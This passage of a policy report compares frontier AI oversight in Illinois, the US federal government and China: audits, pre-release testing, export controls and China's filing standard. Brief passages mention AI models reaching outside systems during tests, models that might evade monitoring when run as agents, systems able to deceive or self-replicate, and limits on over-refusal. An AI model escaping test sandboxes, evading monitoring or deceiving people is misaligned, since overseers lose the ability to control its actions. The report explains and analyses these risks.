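- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

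The Act's penalties apply only to developers. An auditor who certified something false could be held liable only under other laws, such as those on fraud or negligence.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The redaction rules are the same as for California's transparency reports, so the developer can remove material such as trade secrets. The Act entitles officials who request the report only to a redacted version. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted report in an investigation, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests.

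Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would let researchers compare many reports automatically if developers use similar formats.

### Checking procedures, not safety

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking each new model 200 virology questions before release, and to adding safeguards if the model answers more than 80 percent correctly. A model scores 65 percent, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff tested the right version, marked the answers correctly and reported the score, so the developer has complied. But if the questions covered only textbook knowledge, the model might still be very good at guiding someone through laboratory work, and the Act does not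 require the auditor to point this out. If staff had run the same test a day after release, the auditor would have found a deviation, even if the model was harmless.

The section that auditors check bans misleading statements, which lets them address safety a little more directly. If a developer publicly cited its virology test as evidence of safety, but internal messages showed that it considered the test worthless, an auditor could report that.

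An audit could also have helped with the California complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's public documents, but an auditor could have read the internal evidence on whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger the disputed safeguards.

### The arguments over mandatory audits

Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But such companies rarely have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for requiring an audit. Even if an audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Kudon also argued that $500 million will come to seem a small sum as the industry grows, which is a fair point, and legislators may have to raise the threshold. His argument that companies adapting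 other developers' models could fall under the definition is doubtful, because such companies usually add little training compute of their own.

Kudon's point about uniformity was stronger, because the audit requirement departs from the idea that three states would start from the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill even though they would have to pay for audits. OpenAI cited the effort to create a national standard.

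The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in an early draft to stop his "next-door neighbor" from conducting audits. Legislators then added the requirements on competence and independence, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification.

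In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski point out that no licence, registry or professional board exists for auditing AI developers. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but they test models and do not normally certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers they would audit. The Malackowskis' company sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a larger market, but the problem is real. They overstate one part of it when they write that the statute forbids these research relationships. The statute forbids a financial interest but does not define the term, so an unpaid research partnership might be allowed.

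Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, concluded that the requirement was premature. The NYU center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for expertise. It also considers the audit modest, because checking whether a company followed its own framework doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model's safety. The Malackowskis argue similarly, crediting the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession of auditors. But accountants already had state licences by then, so Illinois has less to build on.

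These modest requirements also make box-ticking likely, because developers already have a reason to promise little and audits strengthen it. The NYU center gives the example of a commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer satisfies whether or not it consults anyone. The center wants other states to set standards for what a framework must contain. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, supports the bill but worries that such modest requirements could become the long-term norm.

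A procedural audit is still worth having. In California and New York, no outsider has a legal right to see the records behind a transparency report before an investigation starts. In Illinois, an auditor will have that right every year, so a developer that skipped a promised test will have to hide the omission from the auditor. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits fit that approach because they let developers design their own tests and check only whether those tests were carried out.

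Illinois has also tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. A developer may follow a federal law instead of the state Act only if the state's emergency management agency has designated that law, and the agency may designate only a law that requires substantially equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override the state Act altogether.

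## The US federal government: voluntary access before release

No federal law requires a developer to publish a report, file a statement or submit a frontier model for testing before releasing it. The federal government asks for early access instead, and the largest American developers have agreed to provide it. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Critics on the left and the right now argue that, in practice, developers need official permission.

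### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements let NIST receive each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service.

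On May 5, 2026, the administration announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The consultancy EY notes that some developers had promised early access before any executive order invited them to.

Officials who test a model can discover things that its system card leaves out, but the public may never hear of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI also cannot delay a release, so if its testers find a serious weakness, they can only ask the developer to fix it.

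### How Mythos changed the policy

In March 2026 the administration was still proposing a light-touch national policy. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Such a model can help a bank find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, or help a criminal break in through them. Whoever gets the model first has an advantage, so the government now had a strong interest in who received new models and in what order.

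The Washington Examiner opinion article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) describes infighting among officials, some of whom wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which a company cannot sell until the agency has approved it. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version on June 2, without a ceremony.

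### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the main responsibility.

The NSA's director must consult other officials, such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, before designating a "covered frontier model" based on the classified cyber benchmark. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

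Unlike a compute threshold, this test can cover a small model that is very good at hacking, but hacking is the only danger it covers. The order's text would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if it gave expert help with a biological weapon.

The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government may have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners.

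The 30 days end when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe the process as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1. It could give officials access from September 1, two months before the public release. It could also wait until September 30 and still take part, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The order also does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public does.

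The partners are central to the order's purpose of letting defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. Another section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the infrastructure operators that should get help accessing cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under the framework, officials and the developer together choose the early customers, which the developer would otherwise do alone. A company they leave off the list has to wait, even if a competitor is on it.

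The order promises to protect developers' secrets, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of model details and cyber threat data could attract attackers. The Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Officials may therefore learn much more about a model than they would from California's transparency report, without any of that information becoming public.

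The order does not mention CAISI, the office with the signed testing agreements. The lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department acting through NIST, but CAISI itself has no formal say over which models count as covered. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a federal frontier AI bill, objects to placing such decisions inside the national security agencies, where outsiders find it harder to question them.

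The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials may set up under section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for ignoring the clause.

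### The export controls of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had published Fable 5's system card three days earlier. Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, but these cut off access for the entire public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Congressional Research Service describes the measure as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

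Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on August 4 that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned to the market. Officials did not publish a standard that the models had failed or later met. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that American developers can now lose a flagship product with little warning, "under criteria the public has never seen". Other companies could not learn from a decision on Fable how to avoid the same treatment.

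Anthropic had held a testing agreement with the government for almost two years. An agreement to provide early access evidently does not protect a developer if officials become worried after release.

OpenAI was the next company affected. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead launched a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day, 13 days later than planned.

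Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. No delay or order was reported.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework around the order's deadline. An official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini adds that various smaller companies attended, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

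What outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about these talks. Nolan's summary of the reports includes these points:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had clearly defined neither condition.
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
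- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- The submitted model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of access.

Testers who receive a nearly finished model see the safeguards that customers will see, so their results apply to the actual product. But if they find a serious problem, the developer may have already announced a launch date and will have little time to retrain the model. Testing an earlier version would leave more time, but testers might find problems that the developer was going to fix anyway.

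Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Such a limit would significantly restrict internal use, which release rules mostly do not cover. The word could also mean government employees, because the executive order requires protection against insider risks when the government has access. Without the framework's text, it is hard to tell which reading is right.

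The administration has not explained why it keeps the framework secret. Forlini mentions national security and a wish to avoid input from outside experts as possible reasons. National security could justify hiding the benchmark's questions, since a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them, but it is a poor reason to hide who reviews a model, how long they have or what the developer can do if it disagrees. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers would at least know whether they faced review.

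Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that it couldn't work if only technology companies knew its contents. By September 9, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information.

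The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unpublished on October 13, the latest date with clear confirmation. One question Conner leaves open is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain because its own institute tests models before release.

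### The exemption for open-weight models

According to three people familiar with the policy, the White House's AI vetting plan would not apply to open-weight or open-source models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). It would focus on the best products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There are practical arguments for this. Open models were still less capable than the leading closed ones, and Washington wanted to avoid heavy rules that could help China catch up. A voluntary American scheme also gives a company like DeepSeek no obvious reason to share a model with the NSA a month before release.

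For American open-weight developers, though, the exemption seems backwards. The government could take Fable 5 off the market after release, but it could not have recalled published weights, so the case for early access is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The exemption may not please the developers it spares. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A company catching up with the leaders gains from avoiding a review, but it loses if hospitals or banks start to treat the review as a mark of quality. Stan reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview, so these developers had little chance to raise the problem.

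### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that voluntary access amounts to a licensing regime. He argues that no single step created the regime, but that together the steps let the government set the standards for powerful models, influence who gets them early and decide when the public may have them. Congress never passed a law giving it this role. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as a threat to every other developer, which gives them good reason to think they have no choice but to "volunteer".

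Conner worries about favouritism as well as overreach. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner writes that under secret rules, officials could let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. He presents both dangers as hypothetical and has no evidence that officials have done either.

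Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the system "de facto licensing" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved the prediction correct. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* more neutrally describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

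The administration answers by citing the order's text, under which participation is voluntary and section 3 creates no licence. The table compares that text with the events of June and July.

| Feature of a licensing system | Executive Order 14409 | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer must apply before release | No, it may offer access | OpenAI showed officials its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch |
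| The government can stop a release | Not under section 3 | The government withdrew two Anthropic models under export controls, and OpenAI delayed a launch at its request |
| Developers can read the criteria | No, the benchmark is classified | Officials published none |
| A refused developer can appeal | No procedure | Anthropic negotiated with the government |

Conner is right that the government has shown it can keep a model from the public. The voluntary framework matters less than the export controls that back it. As long as officials can use those controls again, developers have much more reason to comply with a request to delay a launch than they had with a request from CAISI in 2024.

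But "licensing" also overstates how settled the system is. The government acted against Anthropic before the framework existed, so it cannot have been punishing the company for refusing to join. OpenAI's delay also came before the framework was final. Both cases involved closed models whose hacking abilities worried officials, and developers of open-weight or less capable models seem to have released theirs without seeking permission. Only a few large companies face something like a licence.

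A real licence might be an improvement for those few companies, because an applicant can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The Atlantic Council also prefers legislation, because a later president can easily undo an executive measure.

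### The September accord

The White House's next agreement with developers covers their internal controls instead of government access. Trump and representatives of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The White House called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign.

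The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
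- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The part about hacking responds to a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems during tests.

The reported terms include no promise to publish audit results or send them to the government. The auditor reports to the company's board, so even a damning audit could stay inside the company. The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised a public report on each significant new model, but it goes further by requiring an outside check on a company's controls. Illinois will also require audits, but it will make developers publish a redacted copy.

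Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump argued that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models, and he praised the companies for policing themselves. That argument fits poorly with his own order, which asks the NSA to examine them.

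Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord's main value might be as a precedent for such a law, since a legislator seeking mandatory audits could point to six large developers that have already accepted the idea in principle.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The task force will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is a much wider group than saw the August framework.

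*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that date, it ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of and accountability for models. A policy based on that report could cover biological risks, which the June order's benchmark leaves out.

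According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration's language has become firmer since it praised self-policing in September, but developers who ignore the task force face no penalty unless an agency has the legal power to impose one.

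### Federal bills and state laws

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to replace the current mixture of requests and emergency powers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Conner describes this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with both the risks from frontier models and the president's power to restrict those models.

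The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft as of July, is closer to the state laws. According to Tech Policy Press, its main elements are transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. The Congressional Research Service describes Congress's choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing before release.

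Neither option was close to becoming law when the companies signed the accord. Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump still opposes legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was elusive.

Trump has tried harder to remove state rules than to create federal ones. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot override those laws himself, and Congress, which can, has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and later attempts to override state rules have not succeeded either.

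A single federal standard would have advantages over several state laws, especially if it gave federal testers a legal right of access and let developers know what to expect. But the federal government does not currently require developers to publish any document about a new model. If Congress overrode the laws in California, New York and Illinois without replacing their requirement for transparency reports, American developers would again decide what to publish, while the NSA tested some of their models in secret.

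## China: security assessment and filing before public service

China requires companies to assess most generative AI services and file them with the authorities before offering them to the public on the mainland. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the procedure with its provincial offices. The duty depends on who will use a service, not on training compute, so it applies to a modest public chatbot but not to a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally.

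The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The April draft also covered research and development and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version excludes research and development and requires providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

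### Three procedures with similar names

People use the word "filing" loosely for three procedures, which differ in what the company submits and when.

The oldest requirement is algorithm filing, which comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These rules cover services such as short-video feeds, search rankings and online shopping. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning roughly that it could influence what many people think or do. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that rules on synthetic media extended this duty in January 2023 to companies that generate text, voices or images, and to those that supply the technology. Providers must describe their algorithm on a national website within ten working days of starting the service, so they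 can file after launch.

Filing a generative AI service, often called large-model filing, is much more demanding. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but the CAC built a separate procedure around the assessment. A company must complete this procedure before opening the service to the public.

A developer whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed only needs to register with the local cyberspace office. The underlying model does not need a new assessment. A developer that retrains the model may need a full filing of its own.

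| Procedure | What it covers | Where the company applies | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm and its purpose | National website | Within ten working days of starting the service |
| Generative AI service filing | A model offered to the public as a service | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Before launch |
| App registration | An app or function that calls a filed model | Local office | Before launch |

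A company that launches a chatbot on its own model normally completes both the algorithm filing and the service filing, which helps explain why news reports confuse the two.

### One applicant's route

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a language model and wants to launch a chatbot. It asks the city's cyberspace office for the application form and prepares five attachments:

- a report on its security self-assessment
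- the service agreement that users will accept
- the rules its data annotators followed
- the list of keywords it blocks
- the questions it used to test the model

The self-assessment report takes the most work, and the company can write it in-house or hire a third party. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the chatbot through an account or interface that the company provides. If officials find problems, the company revises the service and tries again.

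Once the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the central CAC, which reviews it and can run its own tests. A successful applicant receives a filing number, and the CAC lists the service in its next public notice.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for these steps. In February 2026, Beijing officials reported that one-to-one guidance for applicants had helped cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies elsewhere may wait longer, because Beijing has more filed models than any other city and its officials have had more practice than most.

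There is no published list of grounds for refusal either. An applicant can fail because its documents are incomplete, it misses one of the numerical pass marks described below, or officials get its chatbot to produce forbidden content. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt without learning exactly why. It asked other companies what to change and passed the second time, after months. The CAC does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how common such experiences are.

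### Is it approval?

The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, and is legally distinct from a licence (*xuke*). China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries and agencies from creating new licences through their own rules, so the Interim Measures, which are such rules, cannot create one. On paper, therefore, the company informs the CAC about its service and the CAC records it.

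In practice, the filing requirement is an approval requirement. A company cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public until it has a filing number, which it receives only if officials accept its security assessment and the model passes their tests.

Applicants would be better protected if the law called the procedure a licence instead of a filing. The Administrative Licensing Law normally gives an authority 20 working days to decide on a licence, with a possible extension of ten. An authority that refuses must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. These rules would help a company that waits months for a filing and then gets a vague refusal. American critics of the White House's secret testing framework make a similar point about US developers, though China at least publishes the standard that applicants have to meet.

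The CAC also supervises services after launch. Under the Interim Measures, officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. They can also order the provider to correct violations or suspend the service. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that by July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a national campaign. That figure covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many companies had skipped the filing.

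### The assessment in numbers

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) sets out the details of the assessment. This national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The prefix GB/T means that it is recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. Some of the largest applicants, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped to draft it, together with universities, a national cybersecurity centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

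The security assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting anything from a source, such as a website, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The provider repeats the check after collection, filters the remaining data, and then tests the filtered data.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
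|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data for each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
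| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The provider writes its own test questions. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 to test the model's answers and two banks of at least 500 each to test its refusals, and it must update all three at least once a month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

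An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider can't make a poorly trained model pass by adding a strict filter. The score therefore also gives some information about the model's weights.

The limit on refusals, the last test in the table, prevents a model from passing by declining every question about politics. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. Developers therefore have to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than training it to refuse.

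These numbers are almost unchanged from the technical document that applicants used before, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260. The 2024 document also required providers that built on another company's foundation model to choose one that was already filed. The 2025 standard omits this requirement but recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses.

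A provider should repeat the assessment in-house after an important update to its model. The standard does not define "important", so Chinese providers have much the same freedom to interpret it as Californian developers have in deciding whether they have substantially modified a model.

### How hard is it to pass?

The pass mark for answers applies to the average over all 31 risks, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on some of them. If a bank had exactly 2,000 questions, with 50 on each political risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on each of those risks. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25 questions on one risk would lose only 2.5 percentage points. If it failed every question on three political risks but answered all the others acceptably, its expected score would still be 92.5 percent. Officials can catch such a model in their own tests,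 but they do not publish the questions or pass marks for those tests.

The rules on personal information look much stricter by comparison. If officials applied them literally, few datasets taken from the open web could meet them. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and if any item contains personal information, the provider must show that the person consented or that another legal ground applies. If only one item in 1,000 contained personal information without such a justification, a sample of 4,000 would include about four of these items on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 2 percent.

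The assessment also covers copyright. The assessor checks at least a tenth of the open-source datasets for compliance with their licences. For data that the provider collected itself, the assessor checks 1,000 items for records of where they came from, and another 100 for signs that the owner had forbidden collection, such as a notice to web crawlers. The EU's AI Act requires a policy on such notices, whereas under the Chinese standard the assessor tests whether the provider respected them.

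In a note to its May 2026 English translation of the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given fierce competition in China's AI industry and the speed at which companies release new models. If officials insisted on the privacy test, for example, they would have to reject most applicants, so they presumably accept evidence of filtering and consent procedures instead.

### Which risks count most

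The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups and does not weight them equally.

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | None |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | None |

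The risks grouped under socialist core values are mainly political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The group also includes promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Discrimination covers nine grounds, including ethnicity, belief, region, gender and health. The seven risks to other people's rights include violations of privacy and of personal information rights.

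The first two groups account for at least 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks, or 75 percent. The standard sets a minimum number of keywords only for these two groups, and the bank of questions to refuse has to cover only them. A provider can distribute the remaining questions as it likes, but one that does only the minimum will test political and discriminatory content far more thoroughly than privacy.

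This is because the rules come from the CAC, which has long supervised news sites and social media and treats a chatbot as another way for content to reach the public. Moderators at Chinese social networks would recognize much of the list. Some of it also overlaps with testing elsewhere, since Anthropic's system card reports tests on political bias and violent content.

### Weapons and loss of control

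None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that escapes human control. These are the main subjects of the EU's Code of Practice and of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent could fall under the standard's entries on promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering someone's health, and a careful provider would include such questions. But the assessor would record only that the model gave an unacceptable answer. Unlike Anthropic's biology tests, the standard does not call for specialists to judge whether the instructions would work or how much they would help someone with basic training.

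The assessment is even less able to detect loss-of-control risks. A model that answers 1,000 questions acceptably might still evade monitoring when a company runs it as an agent for several hours. To find out, testers would have to give it tools and a long task, then examine what it did.

SAC/TC260's earlier document, from 2024, advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including systems able to deceive people or replicate themselves, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses both weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance, and applicants do not have to meet it to file.

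New rules in 2026 have mostly concerned other subjects. Measures on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect in July, according to Merits & Tree. The same month, China's main planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law. That law or a revision of the standard could add tests for severe risks. For now, the filing gives officials little evidence about the dangers that most worry American and European regulators.

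### What the public register shows

The CAC began publishing a national list of filed services in April 2024 and now adds to it every couple of months. By the end of 2025, the CAC had recorded 748 services, and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 446 of those filings and 330 of those registrations in 2025, more of each than in all previous years combined.

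Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more services and 46 more apps for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert reports another 72 services and 49 apps for March and April. If the CAC removed none, the totals reached 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April 2026. In July, the CAC announced the filing of seven services that run on mobile phones.

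Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January, which the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put at 30 percent of the national total. The city advertises the figure as an economic achievement, along with the number of registered users. Local governments compete for AI companies, so a provincial office has some interest in seeing its applicants pass.

An entry gives the name of the service, the company, its province, and the number and date of the filing. Providers must also display the model's name and number in their products, so a buyer can look them up. The entry does not include:

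- the security assessment or its results
- the model's size, training compute or training data
- any conditions that officials set
- applications that failed or are still waiting

The listed names often refer to a product family instead of a version. Baidu's entry, for example, is for Ernie Bot, a chatbot that has run on several generations of models. The entry therefore shows that Baidu filed the service, but not which of its models the officials tested.

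The older algorithm register is somewhat more informative, because companies also submit a short public description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. Under the generative AI standard, a service should instead use its own website to name suitable users and purposes, describe the service's limitations, and summarise the models and algorithms it uses.

The Chinese register is much better than anything in the United States for checking whether a particular service has been through the official procedure. California has no register, and the lists planned in New York and Illinois will name only companies. But California requires large developers to include the results of their risk assessments in transparency reports, while in China those results stay with the company and the CAC.

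### Services that do not need to file

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can give its employees an unfiled model for drafting reports, and a laboratory can train and test models without filing them. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to foreign customers is also exempt.

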